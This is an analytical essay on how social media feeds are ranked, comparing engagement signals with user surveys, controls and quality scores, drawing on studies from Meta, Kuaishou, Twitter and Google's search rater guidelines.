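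Looking at the most exposed 5% of users can reverse a judgment based on the average. Suppose unhealthy videos make up 2% of the feed for 95% of users and 70% for the other 5%. The average is 5.4%, slightly better than if they made up 6% of everyone's feed. But the most exposed 5% would be far better off under the second arrangement, with 6% unhealthy videos instead of 70%. Singh and colleagues' method reduced the proportion of unhealthy items both on average and in the worst case.

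The method still needs someone to decide which items are unhealthy, and it protects the most exposed users, who may not be the most vulnerable. The top 5% by exposure would include a fitness coach who watches a hundred diet videos a week but not a teenager who would be harmed by watching ten. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) later applied conditional value at risk to recommendation more generally, training a system to focus on the users it serves worst.

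Users can also report what they don't want. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) uses such yes-or-no reports to keep the rate of unwanted recommendations below a chosen limit. It replaces risky items with ones the user has already seen and did not report. For the video app Kuaishou, the user must also have watched the replacement for long enough. This should work well for someone who dislikes what harms her. But if the viewer with an eating disorder watches diet videos to the end and never reports them, those videos will count as safe replacements.

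A user's appetite for certain items may come partly from earlier recommendations. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021) ask how anyone could check whether a food recommender is fostering unhealthy habits or merely reflecting its users' interests. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model this influence in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. In a film recommendation experiment that combined real and synthetic data, their policies did better than the alternatives at raising clicks and reducing harm together.

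### How far the comparison holds

Human recommenders also chase sales. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield repeat an example from the economics of incentives, in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which leads them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The mechanics know that customers would be furious, but customers can't easily check a diagnosis. Implied terms therefore restrain people only if somebody is likely to notice a breach, and much of the harm a feed does is hard to notice. Human editors may also have no advantage in diversity, since Stray and colleagues cite evidence that news personalisation does not seem to produce a less diverse selection than they do. The comparison shows only that people have information that ranking models lack, not that they use it well.

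When part of a job is easy to measure and part is not, strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the rest, so it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores. For the same reason, it may be better to give clicks less weight in ranking when the signals for everything else are weak.

Conflicts between norms are a harder problem. A town librarian answers mainly to one community, while a global platform serves thousands. A family may film an animal sacrifice to record a religious festival, and viewers elsewhere may see the footage as cruelty. A system that predicted each community's reaction could avoid some offence, but its predictions would not establish which community was right. Some communities would condemn a video that comforts a gay teenager, and a system that deferred to them would hide it from that teenager.

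A system that infers norms may also merely imitate people's judgement. Sometimes this doesn't matter, since a worker who avoids the vase only because they fear the bill leaves it as intact as one who cares about it. It matters more when the system searches millions of items for the highest score, because the search will favour items whose faults the imitation misses. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, describe a related weakness of explicit rules. An optimiser tends to settle at the limit of what the rules allow, so a system limited to 20 diet videos a day could easily end up showing 20 every day. They recommend broad principles that people interpret, and argue that deep learning captures intuitive knowledge better than a short list of rules can. They acknowledge that their proof covers only a simple class of problems, and a learned model of norms will also have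 limits at which an optimiser can settle.

### Richer models of value, and the institutions around them

Even if a company's ranking model accounted for norms perfectly, the company would still have its own targets. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that society has to align institutions with what people value at the same time as it aligns AI systems. In its recommender example, a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement in the recommender's data, daily active users in the company's reports and quarterly revenue in the financial markets, losing information at each step. Improving the ranking model will achieve little if managers reject any version that lowers daily use.

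Edelman and colleagues attribute part of the loss to how each level represents what people care about. A list of preferences, like a log of clicks, doesn't show why someone made a choice. Written instructions keep more of the meaning but don't specify how values relate to each other. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI system told to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the concepts. Edelman and colleagues object that such a system simply matches patterns from its training data. The same objection would apply to models that score posts against written values.

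One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which include information such as the reasons for a value and its connections to other values and to social practices. One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice. In one case, participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. Some initially wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion, then went on to mention chances for her to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. Interviews like these might help a recommender distinguish a wish for friendship from a habit of scrolling through friends'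 posts. However, people's acceptance of the procedure is not evidence that a feed built on it would be better.

A better description of values would not by itself give a company a reason to act on them. Platforms already have some reason to, because advertisers, journalists and courts can punish them for certain recommendations. Edelman and colleagues suggest adding intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they contributed to those consumers' flourishing, as the consumers understood it. A platform paid this way would gain from learning that a user was trying to stop gambling. Somebody would still have to measure how much a feed had improved the user's life, in a way the platform could not manipulate. Edelman and colleagues list this among their open questions and describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

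## Asking users whether an item was worth seeing

A stated preference is what a person says she wants when asked. Asking would show whether the user who replied furiously to the political clip was glad to have seen it. At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, five of the seven platforms said they already surveyed users about single items.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) explains why survey answers might be better evidence than clicks. It places each signal on four scales: how deliberately the user acts, how much effort the act takes, whether the user states a preference or the platform infers it, and how clear the meaning is. Survey answers are at the deliberate, stated and clear ends. Even follows count as ambiguous, since people sometimes follow accounts they dislike to monitor them. These placements are the institute's judgements. Experiments are needed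 to show whether ranking by survey answers improves a feed, and several now exist.

### From one question to a ranking signal

The platform attaches a survey question to a small random share of the times it shows someone an item. Randomness matters because a few heavy users produce most of the likes and comments, and because people can game both engagement and controls but can't choose when a survey will appear.

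Even a random survey can miss part of the feed, depending on when it appears. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta survey that could follow any recommended video, including one the user had skipped. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that appears only after the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This rule avoids asking users who have barely seen the video, but it also leaves out videos that users disliked at once, so the answers overstate how satisfied users are with the whole feed.

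The survey is usually a single question. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a small panel that doesn't interrupt playback, and users can choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The company shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of the time, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

The people who answer differ from those who don't, and the platform has to correct for this. Suppose it asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users whether a video was worth seeing (these figures are invented). Of the heavy users, 100 answer and 80 of those say yes. Of the light users, only 20 answer and 8 of those say yes. That makes 88 yes answers out of 120, or 73%. But each heavy user who answered represents 10 people and each light user represents 50, and with those weights the figure is 60%. Bakhshi and colleagues estimate each user's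 chance of answering from age group, region, activity and time on the platform, and weight the answers accordingly. This corrects only for traits that the platform can observe. If light users who hated the video were more likely than other light users to dismiss the question, 60% is still too high.

A model then learns to predict what everyone else would have answered. Bakhshi and colleagues use a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. They count the top two points of a five-point scale as a yes and the bottom two as a no, and leave out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. Many of the inputs are predictions that the ranking system already makes, such as how likely this user is to like this video. The model therefore learns which patterns of behaviour tend to go with a yes. Two people with the same history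 and the same predicted behaviour get the same prediction, even if one of them would say that the video was not worth watching.

Finally the platform adds the prediction to the score. Bakhshi and colleagues leave most items alone and change only those about which the model is fairly sure:

- if the predicted probability p of a good answer is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α
- if p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p)

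In the first example, the angry clip (A) scored 0.85 and the explainer (B) scored 0.48. Suppose the model gives the clip a p of 0.20 and the explainer a p of 0.80, and let α be 0.3 and β be 0.5 (again invented). The clip falls to 0.76 and the explainer rises to 0.78, so the explainer now ranks above the clip. Choosing α and β is a separate problem of weighing judgement against engagement. The thresholds also allow for considerable error. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that users would rate 80% of the items above it well, and the lower one so that users would rate 60% of the items below it badly. The system therefore lowers some items that users would not rate badly, and these make up about 40% of the items it lowers.

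Li and colleagues train the ranking model itself on users' answers instead of adding a term to the score. In ordinary training, the answers have almost no influence because clicks and viewing times far outnumber them, so the system learns from the answers in a small, separate set of parameters that the behavioural data cannot overwrite. It then uses direct preference optimisation, a technique from chatbot training, to push the main model towards ranking videos that users called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. In a seven-day test in two settings, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

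To check that the answers were meaningful, Li and colleagues compared them with behaviour. Users who said they were dissatisfied with a video also showed weaker signs of interest in it than they did on average. This agreement gives some reassurance, but the answers are worth collecting only because they sometimes differ from behaviour. The most interesting cases are those in which someone watches to the end and then says she is dissatisfied.

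### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter, is the best-known independent comparison of engagement ranking with stated preferences. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them and covered the page while it worked, so that participants couldn't read ahead. At the same time, the researchers requested from Twitter's data service the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

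Participants then saw the tweets from both feeds mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how they thought the author felt, how they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The last answer measured stated preference. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, said whether it expressed animosity towards a political out-group (people on the opposite side from the author), and said how it made them feel about each side.

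The table gives the main differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings in the chronological feed were spread.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Out-group animosity in political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
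| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people liked the tweets Twitter chose for them very slightly better than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, but they liked its political selections less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The political difference is modest. If ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed about 45 times in 100. Still, a system with a great deal of data about each user should do better than chronological order, and on political tweets it did worse by this measure. Participants were also comparing posts from accounts they had mostly chosen to follow, so their own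 taste for angry accounts can't fully explain the anger.

Milli and colleagues then built a feed from each participant's answers. They pooled the participant's roughly twenty tweets, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity, and more happiness.

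The new feed also contained more agreement. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and almost all of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A conservative reader, for example, would see fewer liberal posts and fewer insults aimed at conservatives, but about as many insults aimed at liberals. The new feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made people feel about either side. These results suggest that people want some political hostility even on reflection, so asking users what is worth seeing may not eliminate it.

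Breaking ties by a second standard is a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, the feed became much less hostile and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. Many tweets tie because users have only three possible answers, so a platform can often apply a second standard without contradicting the user's answers. The tendency towards agreement may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people of the user's own race or religion.

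The exercise with the rebuilt feed was exploratory and used a pool of only twenty tweets. Engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so polite posts from opponents may have been missing. The participants were younger than Twitter's American users in general and more often Democrats, and rating twenty tweets in a row is tiring. Twitter became X in July 2023 and has changed its ranking since, so the audit's figures describe a formula that is no longer in use. The newer study of 715 X users, in which the ranked feed favoured posts that conflicted with their stated values, suggests that the gap persisted.

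### Two surveys at Meta

Milli and colleagues only simulated a feed. Meta has put survey predictions into live ranking and published the results of two systems.

The first is the User True Interest Survey model, which Meta described in January 2026 and uses for Facebook Reels, its short videos. A random share of viewing sessions includes the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Meta had previously inferred people's interests by rules of thumb. Measured against the survey answers, these rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when they identified a video as a match for someone's interests, the person agreed less than half the time. This figure applies to the rules as a whole, not to clicks or watch time alone. The new model raised precision to 63.2% and recall, the share of true matches found, from 45.4% to 66.1%.

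The model's prediction is a term in the final value function, where it gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and lowers those with low predicted interest. The model also helps choose the candidates, which may matter more, since the value function can't promote a video that isn't among them. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%.

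Ratings are likely to rise when a company trains a system on a question and then checks the result with the same question. The other two numbers are more informative because the model wasn't trained to change them. They suggest that the old rules missed videos people were glad to get, including niche ones, which Meta says it now recommends more often.

Asking whether a video matches someone's interests is a good way to detect irrelevant videos, but it isn't designed to detect relevant ones that the person would be better off without. The man who is trying to stop gambling could truthfully say that poker videos match his interests "a great deal", and the viewer with an eating disorder could say the same about diet videos.

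*Retentive Relevance* describes Meta's other system and is named after the survey measure it uses. Bakhshi and colleagues, all at Meta, asked users of a large social platform how likely they were to come back to it for "more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they asked separate samples two older questions, the one about interests and "Was this video worth your time?"

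People who rated a type of content highly on one question tended to rate it highly on the others. Answers to the question about intending to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Intending to return was more closely related to finding the video worthwhile for videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself projects, and to interest for videos about celebrities, fashion and technology.

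Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict whether each user would come back the next day. A model using 28 days of the user's history, their activity that day and details of the video was right 78% of the time. Adding the user's answer to the return question raised its accuracy to 83%. Adding the "worth your time" answer instead left it at 78%, and the interest answer made no significant difference either. Among people with little history on the platform, the return question raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

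In a 14-day live test, feeds that used the predicted answer produced 0.03% more sessions per user, with a margin of error of 0.026 either way, so the true gain might be almost nothing. Signs of displeasure changed more. Reported content fell by about 1.4%, "not interested" presses by 2.6%, and skips by about 0.2%. (The paper labels its changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another; for a count such as sessions only a percentage makes sense.)

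### Whose good the return question measures

Of the three questions, Meta's researchers favour the one that predicts whether people will use Meta's product the next day. It is unclear whether this question measures what is good for the user or is only a better predictor of retention.

When users are asked how likely they are to return, they predict their behaviour rather than judge the video, so even a perfectly accurate answer would show only what they will do. A woman watching renovation videos at midnight could honestly answer "very likely" and be dismayed by it. So could someone who knows she will be back tomorrow to argue under another angry clip.

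One defence of asking people whether they intend to return is that they don't usually plan to return to things they regret. Answering also takes a moment of thought, unlike swiping, and intending to return mostly goes together with finding a video worthwhile (the correlation is 0.63). The live test also supports this defence, because a feed that merely exploited people's weaknesses would probably not have produced fewer complaints. Bakhshi and colleagues go further, saying that this kind of optimisation can resolve the old trade-off between growth and responsibility.

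That claim is stronger than the test can support. A correlation of 0.63 means that the two measures share about 40% of their variation, so they could still disagree on many items. A platform has to choose which measure to follow when they disagree, and an experiment in which everything improves at once doesn't show which it would choose. Complaints are also an incomplete record of harm, since people rarely report the videos they can't stop watching.

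If anything, the prediction results support keeping the questions separate. Knowing whether a person had found a video worth her time did not help predict whether she would return the next day. If returning were a good sign of time well spent, it should have helped at least a little. This doesn't refute the argument that long-run retention tracks value, because the horizon is short and a single video is a small part of anyone's reasons for opening an app. But habit should have the most influence on next-day returns. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether users benefit in the longer run.

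The return question may also predict so well for a more mundane reason. A person who opens the app every morning will probably say that she is likely to return, whichever video precedes the question, and she will probably be right. Her answer then mostly reflects her own habits and gives little of the information about the video that ranking needs. This could explain why the signal greatly improved predictions of who comes back but increased sessions only very slightly once it was used in the feed.

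A platform could settle much of this with an experiment. It would ask the same people both questions about the same videos, find the videos that score high on returning but low on being worth the time, and show those videos less often to a random group of users for six months. If the group became more satisfied and used the app no less, the platform would lose nothing by favouring the judgement over the prediction. If the group used the app less, the platform would know how much use it would give up by doing so.

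### Wording and weak predictions

Small changes to a question can change the answers a good deal. Participants in a workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues said that asking users whether a post angers them often gets a different result from asking whether it would anger others. They also had trouble getting ratings below 4 on five-point scales. Many items are "worth your time", so asking about that doesn't separate the good from the very good. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

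This sensitivity lets a company partly decide what "good" means before any user answers, by choosing a question based on what its answers correlate with. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures, and a company can use such an innocuous question to justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question on these grounds. Meta similarly prefers the return question because its answers correlate with retention.

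The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it could do better in certain cases. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in what people say, which makes them nearly useless for any one item but still of some use over a whole feed. If a platform consistently picks items whose predicted answer is one standard deviation above average, the actual answers should be about 0.2 standard deviations above average, roughly the size of the shortfall that Milli and colleagues found in political tweets. The same model can also do well on cats and badly on politics, which an average correlation hides. A platform that wants better predictions for the difficult subjects has to ask users more questions about them.

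Although these predictions are weak, they can have effects beyond users' ratings. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12%. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention and others that did not, but that they knew of no clear public evidence on the question. The tests by Meta and Kuaishou now provide some, though in each case the company studied its own product over days or weeks. Selection may also bias this evidence, because a survey signal that made people happier with their feeds but less likely to return would tend to fail its launch test, and the company would have little reason to publish the result.

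### Asking about the whole service

User-level surveys ask about the service rather than one item, but they can still be quite specific. YouTube has asked people to tick what was wrong with their homepage that day, with options such as "too many 'clickbait' videos" and "too few videos from new topics/channels". Meta's TRIPS survey tracked how many people said they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past week. These surveys catch problems that classifiers miss, since whether a message is harassment may depend on who sent it and the history between the two people.

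Changes to ranking often affect reports of specific experiences but seldom affect anything broader. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to exchanges between people. This was about as large a change as the company ever makes, and the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared them with a group that had gone six months without the change, it found no difference in general well-being. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of unpleasant social comparison by 2% but also had no effect on well-being.

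Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes usually shift well-being, polarisation and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for a difference of 0.01. Only the largest platforms can collect that many, and none could do so for every change it considers.

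These results may partly mean that feeds matter little to how people's lives go, since so much else affects well-being. But an average can hide a concentrated effect, because a change of 1% across all users might be a change of 10% for a tenth of them. Experiments on individuals also miss effects that work through other people, such as changes in what publishers decide to produce. One workshop participant advised that "a narrow scope works". General well-being is too broad a measure to help a platform choose between two versions of a ranking formula, but a question such as whether strangers are sending unwanted messages to teenagers can guide a decision.

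A better test would adjust people's feeds based on their feedback for long enough to find out whether their lives or attitudes change. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes how academic researchers and Meta employees worked for two years on an experiment that would adjust volunteers' Facebook feeds in this way over several months. The group does not appear to have published any results. Outsiders seldom get this kind of access. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a review of experimental research on social media, names the partnership with Meta on the 2020 American election as the most notable case. Experiments in that partnership changed the ranking algorithm, users' exposure to reshared posts and their exposure to like-minded sources, but none built a feed from users' own ratings.

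### Controls, and who uses them

The platform decides when to survey users, whereas a user can press a control such as "see less like this" whenever she likes, and she expects the feed to change accordingly.

On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use controls other than following an account. Research at Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of the ranked feed at between one and ten percent. Evidence on defaults suggests that this inaction is a poor sign that people are content with what they have. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. If inaction showed a settled preference, the two figures would be much closer. Other Meta documents in the same case report that young users rarely changed their settings and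 found it overwhelming to try.

How a platform offers a choice therefore matters a great deal. On one platform, placing a control on every item increased its use up to tenfold. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025) therefore makes recommendations about defaults as well as choices. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) tested a more active approach on Facebook, with an interface that prompted people to choose which news outlets to follow. The five-week experiment began with more than 3,000 people recruited through Facebook advertisements. The prompt lastingly reduced the partisan slant of the news sources people followed and brought those sources closer to what people had said they wanted. When the prompt included information about the outlets, the sources also became substantially more reliable.

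This seems to conflict with the audit of Twitter, in which stated preferences tilted the feed towards the reader's own side. The difference may come from what people were asked about. A person asked about a single insulting tweet reacts to the insult, but she may think about what sort of reader she would like to be when asked which newspapers she wants to read. Neither answer is obviously truer, but a platform that asks only about individual items will learn only about reactions.

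Negative controls are rarely used but very informative. Facebook users choose negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. In 2022, the company trained a model on light signals of dislike, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post. When it used the model's predictions in ranking, "worth your time" answers rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Surveys can supplement such signals where they are too scarce. *USM* (2024) describes a method for limiting unpleasant experiences that relies mainly on surveys in the feed, because ranking systems otherwise lean towards the more plentiful positive signals.

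Some people use controls such as reporting and blocking to make an opponent's posts less visible, and groups can do this together. Random surveys avoid this problem. Platforms respond by capping how much such signals count, or by giving each user a trust score. These defences work against abuse, but they also mean that a sincere report or block may have less effect than the user expects.

More recent designs try to make controls easier to use by letting people say what they want. The workshop participants expected language models to help, because users' wishes are too varied for any fixed set of switches. They also doubted that people who don't bother to press a button would write a sentence. Several prototypes appeared in 2025, including *Bonsai*, which lets users design their own feeds, and the value sliders of *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) and *Alexandria*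 (2025). Participants in such studies have agreed to try the tool, so their use of it is weak evidence of how many ordinary users would bother.

A written request would give the platform information that clicks and survey answers don't contain. A user who writes "I'm trying to stop gambling, so no poker, even if I watch it" gives a reason, covers videos that don't exist yet, and warns the platform in advance not to trust her own behaviour. Each person who needs this would have to write only one such sentence. The platform would then have to honour the request even when she searches for poker, and decide whether she has changed her mind or is having the lapse she asked for help with.

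## Scoring the quality of an item regardless of who sees it

A quality score is the same for every user, unlike a predicted survey answer, which is specific to one user and one item. The angry political clip gets the same score for the user who replied furiously, the politician's opponents and people who would never watch it. Cunningham and colleagues count scores for an item's origin as quality scores, so a platform can give a copied video a low score even if the original was excellent. Survey answers count only if the platform combines many users' answers into one figure for the item.

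Quality differs from relevance, which is how well an item fits what a particular person is looking for. The contractors who rate Google's search results score quality and relevance separately. In an example from their manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), someone searches for the number of octaves on a guitar, and the result shows the number for a piano, with a link to a good page about pianos. Raters should give this result the lowest score for meeting the searcher's needs but still rate the page medium to high for quality. Quality also differs from preference, since a viewer can enjoy a clip that is unfairly edited.

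A platform can add quality as a term in the value function. In the earlier example, the clip scored 0.85 and the explainer 0.48. Suppose the clip has a quality score of 0.2 out of 1, because its editing misrepresents what the politician said, and the explainer has 0.9. With a weight of 0.6 on quality, the clip's total score rises to 0.97 and the explainer's to 1.02, so the explainer comes first. The quality term gives the explainer the same 0.42 advantage over the clip for every user, but someone who is much more likely to engage with the clip will still see the clip first.

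### Raters, classifiers and fixed rules

Platforms make quality scores in three ways. One is to pay people to rate items using written guidelines, as Google does. Facebook created a paid "feed quality panel" to rate items in its feeds, according to testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021). Cunningham and colleagues add that Facebook used professional raters' ratings of whether posts inform, connect or entertain people. Raters can consider things that clicks don't show, such as whether a claim is true, but they can read only a tiny share of what people post.

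Companies therefore train classifiers, models that learn from the raters' labels and score everything else. YouTube has used predicted labels for "sensationalistic tabloid content" and authoritative content, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. A classifier reproduces any bias in the raters' judgement and also makes its own mistakes.

Fixed rules can score a website without anyone judging its content. Facebook's "click gap" takes account of how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook. A site that gets nearly all its visitors from Facebook is probably optimized for Facebook's ranking system and little else. Facebook has also scored websites by their position in the network of links between sites. Such rules are inexpensive to apply and work in any language, but they measure circumstances that often accompany poor quality rather than quality itself. A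 new local newspaper whose readers all found it through Facebook could look just like a spam site.

### Google's manual for raters

Google's manual for its raters shows in detail how a company can put a standard of quality into words. The raters judge web pages rather than posts in a feed, but Google tells them to ignore the search query when they rate a page's quality, so the same method could work in a feed, where there is no query. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 182-page edition of 11 September 2025 as the current one. Outside vendors employ the raters, who numbered about 16,000 in 2023 by Google's count, and raters have to pass a test on the manual before they start.

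A rater first identifies the page's purpose. If that purpose is to harm or deceive people, the page gets the lowest rating. So does any page that is harmful, untrustworthy or spammy by the manual's definitions, even if it belongs to a government or a university. For every other page, the rating depends on how well the page achieves its purpose, so a humour page can score as high as an encyclopedia entry. The scale has five named points from Lowest to Highest, with half-steps between them.

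The quality of the main content is one of the most important considerations. Google asks raters to judge four things:

- **effort**, meaning how far a human being worked to create satisfying content
- **originality**, including whether the page is the original source
- **talent or skill**, enough to satisfy the people who visit
- **accuracy**, for pages that give information

How much each of these matters depends on the page. The maker of a how-to video needs skill, while medical advice has to agree with well-established expert consensus. Google sets higher standards for subjects it calls "Your Money or Your Life", such as health, financial security and civic affairs. Because a fraudulent shop can have an excellent page, raters must also look up what independent sources say about a site and its authors.

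A single rating doesn't change a page's ranking. Google describes a common test in which raters compare the current search results with those from a proposed change. Rijo reports that Google ran 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023. Pandu Nayak, then the company's vice president of search, testified that year that Google combines ratings across a sample of queries into a measure called information satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100. He estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower it by about half a point, so engineers must care about very small differences.

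Google also uses the ratings more directly, as some of the data from which its ranking systems learn, according to court records. According to the manual, ratings provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results. A low rating for a page of medical advice may therefore affect how the system treats similar pages, even if it has no effect on that page.

### Effort and machine-written text

Generative AI has made the effort criterion harder to apply. The January 2025 edition of Google's rater guidelines defined generative AI for the first time and let raters give the lowest rating to pages whose main content came from automated tools and added little value. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* describes a similar addition to Google's advice for publishers. Using generative AI to produce large amounts of text without human oversight or curation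 now counts as little or no effort, even if the page credits other sources.

Google doesn't treat machine authorship as a fault in itself. In the manual, it calls generative AI a helpful tool that people can also misuse, and it gives credit for work on the systems behind a page as well as on the words. But inventing a human author for AI-generated text counts as deception and earns the lowest rating.

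Raters can't directly see how much effort went into a page. Suppose a nurse writes a paragraph about treating a burn, and a language model produces the same paragraph for a site whose owner never reads it. Both pages give the reader identical information, but by the definition in Google's manual, only the nurse's involved much effort. Google can reply that unchecked text is more likely to contain errors that a rater has no time to find, and that a site with thousands of such pages will contain many errors. That is a good reason to use effort as a proxy for reliability, but a weaker reason to mark down a page that a rater has checked and found correct.

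### Whether engaging items are worse

Quality scores make more difference when the most engaging items aren't the best ones. Many participants in a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held had found negative correlations between quality and engagement at their own companies. These correlations didn't appear everywhere, but participants described them as large. They were often stronger for political and health content, and especially strong for posts that people reshare through long chains.

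Some of the public evidence comes from Facebook's own analyses. In 2019 the company found that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to score as low quality on its internal system. In 2020 it found that users were less likely to call posts with very high reach "good for the world" than the average post, and more likely to call them "bad for the world". Facebook also published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links over 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% of those posts failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied.

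Copying helps to explain the pattern. Another analysis from 2019 found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already attracted a lot of engagement. Ranking by engagement rewards this tactic, which takes less work than making something good.

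Other evidence that people cite shows which posts attract engagement, not whether they are good. One analysis found that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet made people 12% more likely to share it. Another found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. Someone would still have to judge whether those posts were bad, because an indignant post about a minister who took bribes may be accurate and important.

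In 2021, Facebook responded to the problem by no longer ranking political posts higher based on predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop also used modified ranking for political and health content.

The relationship between engagement and quality is difficult to measure from the posts in a feed because the ranking that selected them used both. Suppose a platform has 400 candidate posts, of which 100 are engaging and good, 100 engaging and bad, 100 dull and good, and 100 dull and bad. Engagement and quality are unrelated in this pool. The ranking removes only the posts that are both dull and bad, which leaves a feed where all of the dull posts are good but only half of the engaging ones are. An analyst who looked only at the feed would conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse, even though the filter alone would have produced that pattern.

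Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can make engagement ranking look better for quality than it is. In 2020, moving users to a chronological feed increased views of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's chronological group saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8% higher than other users. These results don't show that engagement ranking improves quality, because the ranked feeds also contained terms that ranked poor content lower.

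A platform could avoid both errors by rating a random sample of candidate posts before the ranking removes any. It could also switch off some quality terms for a random group of users, leave the rest of the ranking unchanged, and measure the effect.

### Two experiments that reversed over time

Facebook switched off some of its quality terms for a randomly chosen group of users. Disabling the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) had the largest effects. After one month, users without these terms were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active overall.

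YouTube lowered the scores of tabloid-style and "trashy" videos. Three weeks later, watch time had fallen by 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

Facebook removed quality terms and YouTube added one, and in both cases the better-quality feed did worse at first and better later. The results fit the idea that people enjoy poor content when it appears but gradually tire of a feed full of it. Neither result proves this. Facebook may have improved its quality terms during those two years, which would have changed the gap between the groups even if users' habits had stayed the same.

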